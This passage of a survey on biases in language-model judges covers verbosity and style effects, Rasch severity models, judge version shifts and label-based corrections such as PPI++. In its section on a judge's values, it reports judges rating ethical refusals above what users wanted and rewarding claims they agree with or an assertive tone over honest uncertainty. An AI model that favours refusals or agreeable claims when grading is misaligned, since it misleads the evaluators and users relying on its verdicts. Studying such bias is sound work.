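| Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1–3 each | 0.05 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

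The correction improved most of the cheap judges, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B had enough pools for the gain to be statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, did a little worse with the correction.

The seven stronger judges found all five of the best answers without help, so length didn't outweigh a false statement. That is a fairly easy test. A judge that spots every false statement can rank these answers correctly and still prefer the elaborate one when the facts are equal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had an estimated bonus of 0.46 for the elaborate version. If that is accurate, it would choose that version in about 61% of comparisons between equally good answers, which matters on a leaderboard of closely matched models. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 come from a single pool each.

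Other work also finds that the bias varies between judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that using stronger judges reduced verbosity bias but did not remove it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs made up of an answer and an expanded version of it. On a scale where 0 means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer version by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise version at −0.12. Formatting had a larger effect on some judges, with style bias of up to 0.76, mostly in favour of markdown over plain prose.

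The judges usually don't favour length itself. In tests with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate answer over the terse one every time, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. Soumik's judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. A study that pads answers with filler may therefore find no bias in a judge that responds strongly to clauses that merely sound informative. This could be one reason results conflict. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite an audit of 21 judges that found almost no verbosity bias.

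### Two versions of the same content

When a judge compares a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, the quality terms cancel, which leaves only the bonus for elaboration, c, and the advantage of coming first, κ:

P(elaborate version wins) = σ(c + κ) when it comes first, and σ(c − κ) when it comes second.

Suppose the elaborate version wins 80% of comparisons when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Applying the inverse of σ gives 1.39 and 0.41. Then c is half their sum, 0.90, and κ is half their difference, 0.49. Evaluators can subtract 0.90 from the apparent quality of every elaborate answer in the pool without assuming that elaborate answers are no better than others on average.

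Xu and colleagues tested this with the four small open judges from their earlier experiment, using between 8 and 40 contents in two versions each. They analysed the same verdicts twice. One analysis gave every version its own quality value, and the other gave both versions of a content the same value. They then measured the loss of fit over a range of values of c:

| Contents | Separate quality values (nats) | Shared quality values (nats) |
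|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0000 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0000 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0000 | 172.7 |

The proof of non-identifiability predicts the zeros. With shared values, the loss is well above the 1.9 nats needed to rule out a value of c, even with eight contents. This improvement comes entirely from knowing which versions have the same quality.

The estimate applies to the kind of elaboration in the experiment. A judge's bonus for empty authoritative clauses may differ from its bonus for headings, a polite introduction or a worked example. To correct a leaderboard in this way, evaluators would need paired versions whose differences resemble those between the models' real answers.

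*VoirDire* (2026) extends the idea to panels of judges. It edits surface features of the answers, records how the judges' scores change together, and uses those changes to identify which shared pattern in the scores comes from style. It was up to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than other ways of combining judges on tasks with a binary verdict or a choice between answers.

### Changing the style of real answers

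*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases by examining real disagreements between people and judges instead of starting from a list of known biases. The researchers then take cases where people and the judge agree, change one feature of the answers, and count how often the judge reverses its choice.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes disagreements from 1,830 cases in five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of choices on average, compared with 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reversed 39.4% of its choices after list rewrites and 36.6% after changes in length. A regression that subtracts the estimated effects corrected about 31.8% of the bias-driven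 shifts.

These rates need a baseline, because judges also reverse some verdicts after harmless rewording or when they grade the same text again. In Yagubyan's experiment, 13.6% of verdicts changed this way. Random variation could account for a good deal of the lower rates in *Auditing the Judge*, but the effect of lists on GPT-4o is probably too large for that explanation.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) included a baseline of this kind in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example with a grand narrative, more emphasis on novelty or a more confident tone. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. A plain version and a simple paraphrase served as controls.

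Their Style Bias Index is the average, over ideas and scoring criteria, of

|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

where each word stands for the score of that version. The plain score cancels, so the index is just the average distance between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. It is also never negative, so random variation raises it. If each score varied independently by about 0.5 points from run to run, a judge that ignored style completely would have an index of about 0.56. The judges in the study had an index of 0.566. Without repeated scores of the same text, that figure alone is weak evidence of a style bias.

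The tests of substance are more worrying, because judges gave the version with stronger substance a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs. When a strong idea in plain language was paired with a weak one in persuasive language, the strong idea scored higher 55.4% of the time, so in nearly half of these pairs it gained no advantage. A tie counts as a failure, and ties are common on coarse scales, so these rates don't mean that the judges were guessing.

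Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to describe the style of each idea and warn the judge not to reward that style. The success rates rose to 75.9% for substance alone and 89.9% when style and substance conflicted, while the style index fell only to 0.501. With this help, the judges could apparently use much more of the content, so their low initial scores weren't due simply to a lack of knowledge.

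### Did the rewriting change the content?

The main objection to these experiments is that a rewrite can alter content as well as style. A list may gain an item, and a shorter version may lose a qualification. An answer that focuses on implementation almost certainly contains different information from one that doesn't. If the content has changed, a judge may be right to change its verdict.

A reversal is justified only if the rewrite changed which answer is better. Evaluators can ask annotators how often this happens, which limits how many reversals could be justified. If annotators found it in 5% of list rewrites, at most 5 of GPT-4o's 39.4 percentage points would be justified.

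The weakest safeguard is telling the rewriting model not to change the content. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instructs GPT-4o to polish or lengthen answers while keeping all facts, logic and conclusions exactly the same. But the prompt for longer answers also allows new examples that restate existing points, and these can easily introduce new facts. Without a check on the output, nobody knows how often this happened.

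An answer key allows a firmer check, because restyling a wrong answer should leave it wrong. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to restyle the wrong answers in JudgeBench. The error rate rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points across seven small open judges, and for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 41.7% to 52.5%. The researchers report that neither added length nor changed answers explain the increase.

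The size of that rise is less certain. Lai and colleagues kept only the styles that increased a judge's errors on JudgeBench, then reported the average increase on the same questions. Some styles would pass this filter by chance, so the average is probably too high. Testing the chosen styles on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

When a question has no answer key, human annotators can check the rewritten answers. Chen and colleagues required agreement of at least 0.75 among their annotators on whether an edit should change the verdict. They also used models from three different families to write the edits, verify them and judge the results, so that no family checked its own output.

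A confident tone is a difficult case because an edit that looks like polish, such as changing "may improve" to "improves", can strengthen the claim. When the criterion is whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, that edit should lower the score, so Chen and colleagues did not count changes to hedging as harmless edits. All seven judges caught a smaller share of the edits that made a claim more certain than of those that made it cover more situations, with an average difference of 0.121. By this standard, the overconfident variants in the study of research ideas may differ from the originals in substance as well as style, and a judge that gives both the same score could be missing an error.

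The safest way to test for bias is with edits that leave the answer's text unchanged. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues added a note to an answer, for example that its author had carefully revised it. They scored answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the note about revision raised scores by 0.78 points on average, while adding explanatory phrases to the text raised them by only 0.16 and scholarly wording by 0.17. The note can't have improved the answer, so its effect is much harder to explain as a response to content. For the two kinds of edit that changed the text, people confirmed that the answers kept their quality.

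Rewriting can also show that style isn't causing a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 mathematics solutions by real students that a judge had misscored by at least two points. When the solutions were put into a standard format with their reasoning unchanged, 88.9% were still badly misjudged. The errors came mostly from the judge's difficulty in following the students' reasoning rather than from untidy presentation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), shortening texts and removing hedges likewise left the gap between two versions of a judge unchanged.

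### Evidence from inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues also looked for these biases in the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They recorded the activations for an original answer and for a version with a surface cue, such as a note that most reviewers disliked it. They kept the pairs in which the cue shifted the score by at least two points and used the differences to find a direction associated with each type of cue.

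They then changed the activations directly, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Adding the direction moves the activations of an unedited answer towards those of an answer with the cue, and subtracting it does the reverse. For three kinds of unfavourable cue, adding the direction lowered the scores of unedited answers, and subtracting it returned the scores of edited answers to near their original level. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The main steering tests used Llama-3.1-8B, an older and fairly small judge.

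These results show that the directions can control the judge's scores but, as Xu, Li and colleagues acknowledge, not that the judge normally uses them to reach a biased score. The results also don't settle whether a preference is a bias, because the researchers had already decided which edits should make no difference to the score. If some of those edits lowered quality, the directions would partly represent quality.

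A direction could also represent "give a lower score" in general, since the researchers derived it from cases where the score changed. They tested this by swapping in the direction for a different cue. The effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the matching direction, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one. So each direction seems to contain something specific to its cue and something the cues share.

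The activations may be more useful for finding suspect verdicts. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, a simple predictor using the activations identified which scores a cue had lowered with an AUC of 0.82. This means that, given one lowered score and one unaffected score chosen at random, it picks out the lowered one 82% of the time. A language model given only the text reached 0.63. Evaluators can use such a predictor only with judges whose activations they can access, which excludes most commercial models.

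Planting real errors in answers would help to show whether errors and style cues move the judge's activations in the same direction. If they do, subtracting that direction will also raise the scores of answers that deserve low ones. If they don't, evaluators could reduce the influence of style without making the judge more lenient towards mistakes.

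## Do a judge's strictness and character distort the comparison?

A strict judge gives lower scores than a lenient one, but the two will often put the same model ahead. Strictness, or severity, distorts a comparison when different judges score different models, such as when a leaderboard replaces its judge but keeps its old scores, or when one judge is stricter towards one model's answers than another's. A judge's values can cause this uneven strictness. For example, a judge that scores refusals highly will favour a model that refuses often.

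### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have the same problem with human markers, and one of the standard tools for it is the many-facet Rasch model. It splits the influences on a score into separate parts for the answer, the judge and the criterion. When judge j scores answer n on criterion i, the odds of a score k against the next lower score are

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θₙ − αⱼ − δᵢ − τₖ

- θₙ is the quality of the answer.
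- αⱼ is the severity of the judge.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion.
- τₖ is the threshold for moving up from k − 1 to k.

Suppose an answer has quality 1.0, the criterion has difficulty 0.2, and the threshold between scores of 3 and 4 is −0.3. For a judge with severity 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so a 4 is e^0.6 = 1.8 times as likely as a 3. For a judge with severity 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.4, so a 4 is e^(−0.4) = 0.67 times as likely as a 3.

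Adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves all the odds unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, for example by setting the severity of human raters to zero.

The model also assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to quality. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model that drops this assumption. It multiplies the distance between an answer's quality and each threshold by the judge's sensitivity. A judge with low sensitivity gives good and bad answers similar scores, which shrinks the gap between two language models' scores even if the judge is neither strict nor lenient.

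### Two judges and two models

Suppose model A's answers deserve 4.0 on average and model B's deserve 3.8. A lenient judge gives those scores, and a strict judge takes 0.6 off each. The last row shows the strict judge's scores if a bias toward A also adds 0.5 points to A's score.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Strict judge | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
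| Strict judge with a liking for A | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

If both judges score both models and neither judge favors either model, A leads by 0.2 under each judge and in the average, so the difference in strictness cancels out. If the strict judge scores only A and the lenient judge scores only B, A gets 3.4 and B gets 3.8, so B appears to lead by 0.4. Scoring more answers in the same way wouldn't correct this.

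The liking for A doesn't cancel, and it raises A's lead in the average of the two judges from 0.2 to 0.45. The judges now disagree about A's lead by 0.5 points, which is a sign of a problem, but the scores don't show which judge is responsible. The lenient judge might instead have a 0.5-point dislike of A, in which case A's true lead is 0.7. A third judge could show which of the two is unusual, but not which is right, and comparing the judges wouldn't reveal a liking that all three shared.

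Even when judges differ only in severity, the effect cancels exactly only on the statistical model's own scale. Suppose A has a quality of 2 and B a quality of 1, and the judges only pass or fail each answer. A very lenient judge, with a severity of −2, passes 98% of A's answers and 95% of B's. A stricter judge, with a severity of 1.5, passes 62% of A's and 38% of B's. The order is the same, but the gap grows from 3 points to 24. The size of a gap in raw scores therefore depends partly on the judge's severity.

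Correcting for severity also leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model to ratings of news summaries by 17 open-weight judges with at most 14 billion parameters, and separately to ratings by people. It then measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion fell from the Rasch model's predictions. On consistency, or whether a summary sticks to the facts in its source, 74.7% of the judges' cases counted as hard to predict, against 50.8% of the people's. On coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. A large deviation may reflect disagreement rather than error, but for these small judges, correcting for severity would leave the most unexplained variation in the consistency scores, which bear on invented facts.

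### How much judges differ in strictness

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured severity in a pre-registered audit, with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. The August 2026 audit made 110,571 calls to 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. Every judge scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The audit also used 1,400 English essays. Students wrote all the essays in both sets, so the results show how judges differ but not how they treat particular language models.

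On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores that averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The usual check on a judge, correlation with human marks, would not have revealed this difference, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. All 12 judges had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56.

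On the English essays, the two trained human raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the eleven judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, so standard deviations give a fairer comparison. By that measure, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

The audit also divided up the variation in the scores of the Brazilian essays:

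| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judges' disagreements about topics | 1.0% |

The 16.7% would largely cancel in a comparison of language models if every judge scored every model. The 14.3% would average out over many questions only if the disagreements were unrelated to which model wrote the answer.

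Severity matters most when a score has to reach a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under human marking but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average error from 100 essays with human marks and subtracted it. Wrongly failed essays fell to 10% of the total, but wrongly passed ones rose to 16%, because the judge also disagreed with people about individual essays.

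A constant correction can also fail because a judge's severity can vary with quality. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this pattern arises because some essays are in the top fifth only because their human marks were too generous. On the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using one human rater to sort the essays and the other to check the judges. The pattern held on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. Where it holds, it makes a strong model and a weak one look closer than they are.

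Strictness also depends on the prompt. Rewording the rubric changed the judges' order of severity only slightly in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89), but much more in English (0.56). Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found a related effect in current judges. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged an answer that encouraged a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. It found a violation when the prompt contained only the rule against regulated advice, but none when the prompt contained the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, including that rule. This inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and was nearly always towards leniency. Two models' violation rates are therefore comparable only if the judge checked both against the same set of rules.

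### The halo effect

When a judge scores several criteria, its assessment of one may affect its scores on the others, which researchers call the halo effect. If a judge favours A's tone, it may also raise A's marks for accuracy and completeness. A would then lead on three criteria, and a reader could mistake one preference for three separate pieces of evidence.

Scores on different criteria can also correlate for a good reason, since able writers tend to do many things well. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to remove the effects of quality, severity and difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining variation in scores correlated between criteria. The average correlation was 0.26 for the judges on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for trained human raters on two sets of the English essays. In the comparison planned in advance, the judges seemed to show a stronger halo effect than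 the human raters.

That comparison mixed different essays and criteria, so Sunkavalli had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The result reversed. On one set, the median judge had a correlation of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved, partly because the second test was added after the first result was known.

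The remedy of scoring each criterion in a separate call has better support. When six inexpensive judges did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But separate calls can't remove a halo that comes from the answer itself, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time.

### Stricter towards some answers than others

Differential rater functioning means a judge's strictness changes with the group an answer belongs to. It is the judge equivalent of a test item that is unfair to one group of people. To test for it, analysts subtract another term, βⱼₘ, from the right-hand side of the Rasch model, with a separate value for each pair of judge j and group m. If a judge is equally strict towards every group, its values are all zero.

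*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this test to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered ten questions about the hatefulness of each of 5,990 social media comments. The groups were the people the comments targeted. The researchers fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at values from earlier human ratings. Each term therefore shows how a model's treatment of a group differs from what those ratings would predict.

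Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. With so many comments, even small differences can be significant. The results are also relative to the human ratings, so if the raters had overlooked some hostility towards Muslims, a model that correctly flagged it would look oversensitive.

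The order of the questions also affected some models. When the researchers put the question about genocide first and the one about sentiment last, the four least capable of the nine models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5) became significantly less likely to flag comments. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving a more hateful rating fell by nearly half.

The same test can compare graded models if answers are grouped by the model that wrote them. The term βⱼₘ then corresponds to the special liking in the two-judge example, with the sign reversed. Fixing quality at the values from human ratings also shows which judge is responsible for a disagreement, as long as those ratings are fair to both models.

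### When a new version replaces the judge

Developers update their models often, and a new version of a judge can differ from the old one as much as an unrelated judge would. Sunkavalli compared five old and new judges on the Brazilian essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, from October 2026, compared five more on proposals for machine-learning research. Its figures are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and positive numbers mean the new judge was more lenient.

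| Old judge → new judge | Texts | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | Essays | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Essays | −133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Essays | −19 points |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | Essays | +125 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | −71 points |
| Qwen 3.5 27B → Qwen 3.6 27B | Proposals | +0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | Proposals | −0.11 SD (may be chance) |
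| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Proposals | +0.45 SD |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Proposals | −0.73 SD |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro | Proposals | +0.42 SD |

Newer judges were not consistently stricter. The 133-point drop is about 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks. If a leaderboard used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score last year's models and 4.6 to score this year's, the new models would seem much worse even if they were just as good. Correcting each version with 100 human-marked essays removed the false decline on average, and 95% of corrections were within 13 points. Evaluators can also detect a change by having both versions score the same small set of texts. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect it in four of Sunkavalli's five pairs, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

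A shift in a judge's average score is the easiest change to correct. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals by 0.80 SD and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43 SD, and these differences nearly cancel in the average. If two versions rank the proposals differently, no adjustment to the old scores can fully reproduce the new ones. In all three pairs of open-weight judges, switching versions changed which proposals were in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than rescoring with the same version did.

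Mistral Small 3.2 failed in another way, by giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It used a normal range of scores on 48 code samples, so the failure was limited to this task.

The researchers tested whether these changes arose because the newer versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges had more knowledge. Giving both versions the same background facts had little effect on the gap, and irrelevant facts changed it at least as much.

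They also tested length and hedging, using the 24 proposals on which the two Gemma versions' disagreement was most unusual. Length was a plausible cause because longer proposals had tended to gain more from the new version. An editing model made two copies of each proposal, one shortened to about 70% of its length with the technical claims kept, and one with hedges and rhetorical emphasis removed but not shortened. Both Gemma versions then scored the original and the edited copies three times. Shortening changed the gap between their scores by 0.02 SD (95% interval −0.15 to 0.21), and removing hedges and emphasis changed it by 0.04 SD (−0.06 to 0.15).

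These results rule out effects larger than about 0.2 SD for this pair of judges. Both versions could still favor or penalize length or hedging, since a shared preference would not change the gap between them.

The judges' written reasons suggest that many of the score changes were not just changes in strictness. Another model compared the old and new reasons for proposals whose scores had changed by at least a point. It classified 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral as the same assessment with a different number. In most of the other cases, the old and new reasons cited different defects. Nobody checked this coding against human readers, but it tracked the changes in score fairly well. If the new judge's reasons cite different problems, the safest course is to rescore every model on the leaderboard with that judge.

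### A judge's character and values

Developers now train models to have a particular character, which could affect how they judge. Garg (2026) tested this by having models trained to have different characters score the same stories (*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, LessWrong, November). The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories written by models with their own character or from their own model family.

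A shift that applies equally to all stories is a form of severity, so it would cancel when a single judge compares models. Favouritism would not cancel, but it was small, so the results are on balance reassuring for model comparisons. Stories may be an easy case, though, because judging them seldom requires agreeing with a factual or moral claim.

A judge's agreement with a claim can strongly affect its rating. The Conversational AI Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of claims on a scale from 1 to 7. All 15 gave higher ratings to claims they agreed with, even when told to judge the rhetoric alone. The largest gap between claims with the same structure was 3.4 points. The lab also fine-tuned a model on a fictional character, and ratings then swung by as much as 6 points, which is good evidence that training on a view can itself change the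 scores. In a test of persuasive writing, a model that shares the judge's opinions could therefore outscore a better writer that doesn't.

Refusals let us compare judges' values directly with users' preferences. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) separated ethical refusals, which cite possible harm, from technical ones, such as saying the model has no real-time data. Judges rated ethical refusals significantly higher than users did, but there was no such difference for technical refusals. Neither kind gives users what they asked for, so the judges seem to have rewarded the ethical reason rather than refusal in general. The study dates from May 2025, so current judges may behave differently.

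How much this matters depends on how often the graded models refuse. Suppose a judge gives ethical refusals one point more than users would. If model A refuses 10% of requests and model B refuses 2%, A's average score gains an undeserved 0.08 points over B's in a test of user satisfaction. On a set of sensitive requests where A refuses 60% and B refuses 20%, A gains 0.4 points. In a test of safety, users' ratings would be the wrong standard, because a user who wants harmful instructions will dislike a proper refusal.

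There is less evidence about hedging and moral tone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 biases, including assertive tone and sentiment. Most judges showed severe bias of several kinds, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to some of them. A judge swayed by assertive tone would penalise a model that states its uncertainty honestly, but measuring the penalty requires cases where the uncertainty is known to be justified.

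Some evaluations deliberately give certain values more weight. *EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another's behaviour against a written constitution, and gives more weight to the verdicts of models that score well. This assumes that models whose behaviour fits the constitution better are also better at judging whether other models' behaviour fits it. If that assumption is wrong, the weighting can make the ranking more distorted. A group of models that read the constitution in the same unusual way would give one another high scores, which would increase the group's influence on the ranking.

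## Can a sample of human labels correct a comparison between two models?

A sample of human labels can correct a judge's comparison of two models if it includes answers from both. People mark some answers as right or wrong, and evaluators use those labels to estimate the judge's errors on the rest. To save money, evaluators may label only one model's answers and apply the same correction to both, which can widen a false gap between the models. Labelling both models' answers avoids this, but using the judge then saves fewer human labels than its low price suggests.

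These methods use labels differently from the anchor gate by Xu and colleagues, where labels only determine whether to apply a style correction. These methods also treat the human labels as correct, although people make mistakes too.

### What a pass rate measures

Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and a share θ of a model's answers is correct. The judge passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It passes wrong answers at a rate of 1 minus its specificity. Its overall pass rate p is therefore

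p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time therefore gets a pass rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.81 + 0.03 = 84%. The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

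The amount of shrinkage depends on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often and 1 for a perfect judge. The formula then becomes

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Here J is 0.6, and 0.6 × 40 = 24. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, the gap shrinks but the order stays right. If the error rates differ, the order can be wrong.

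### Reversing the formula

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

For the weaker model, this gives (0.60 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. The paper estimates sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample, and its confidence interval allows for chance error in both the sample and the test.

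Suppose models A and B both answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers from either model, but it also passes 50% of A's wrong answers and only 20% of B's. A's pass rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%, and B's is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 69% | 9 |
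| Both corrected with B's error rates | 83% | 70% | 13 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 47.5% | 22.5 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 70% | 70% | 0 |

If B is an older model with existing labels and A is new, evaluators might well use the judge's error rates on B for both models. The correction then widens a false gap from 9 points to 13.

When a correction assumes the same error rates for both models, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so the gap always grows. As long as J is positive, the gap also keeps its direction, so the correction cannot fix the ranking if the judge has put the wrong model ahead.

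### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. The refined version, PPI++, estimates a model's accuracy as

share correct among labelled answers + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people label 100 of A's answers and find 68 correct. The judge passes 75% of those answers and 78% of A's other answers. The labelled answers therefore seem slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate of A's accuracy should rise above 68%. With λ = 0.49, it becomes 0.68 + 0.49 × (0.78 − 0.75), or about 69.5%.

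The judge's leniency towards A raises both pass rates, so it cancels in the difference. Evaluators choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. The better the judge's verdicts track the labels, the larger λ is. If J is close to 0, so is λ, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels.

PPI++ requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction does not need a random sample, provided the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the full test. Suppose people label B's answers to a harder set of questions, and only 50% are correct. The judge passes 55% of those answers and 69% of the answers in the full test. PPI++ then estimates B's accuracy at about 60%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 70%. Harder questions often change the judge's error rates too, and then both estimates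 are wrong.

### A reversed result in biology

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option.

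The answer key replaced human labels. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample, and the rest served as the test. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, while PPI++ split the same total number of labels between the two models.

The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
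|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.008 (−0.086 to 0.072) |
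| PPI++ | +0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | +0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges put Qwen well ahead. The shared correction made Qwen's false lead about two to three times as large. With Mistral Large as the judge, the corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 24%, but its true accuracy was 77%.

The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Some of those failures may be reasonable, because a model can reach the right option by poor reasoning, which the judge assessed but the answer key doesn't check. A judge doesn't always favour models from its own family, since Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 by about 10 points.

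In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied, but the raw pass rates and the shared correction both gave Qwen a statistically significant lead. PPI++ correctly showed no clear difference.

PPI++ got the direction right in biology but overstated Gemma 3's lead. The labelled sample probably explains most of the overstatement. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 got 46 of the 239 labelled questions wrong and Qwen got 76 wrong, a lead of 0.126 for Gemma 3 in that sample. The labels alone would also have overstated the lead, and adding the judges' verdicts did not bring the estimate closer to the truth. The estimates for both judges used the same labelled questions, so their similar results are not independent evidence of a flaw in PPI++.

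### Youden's J as a warning sign

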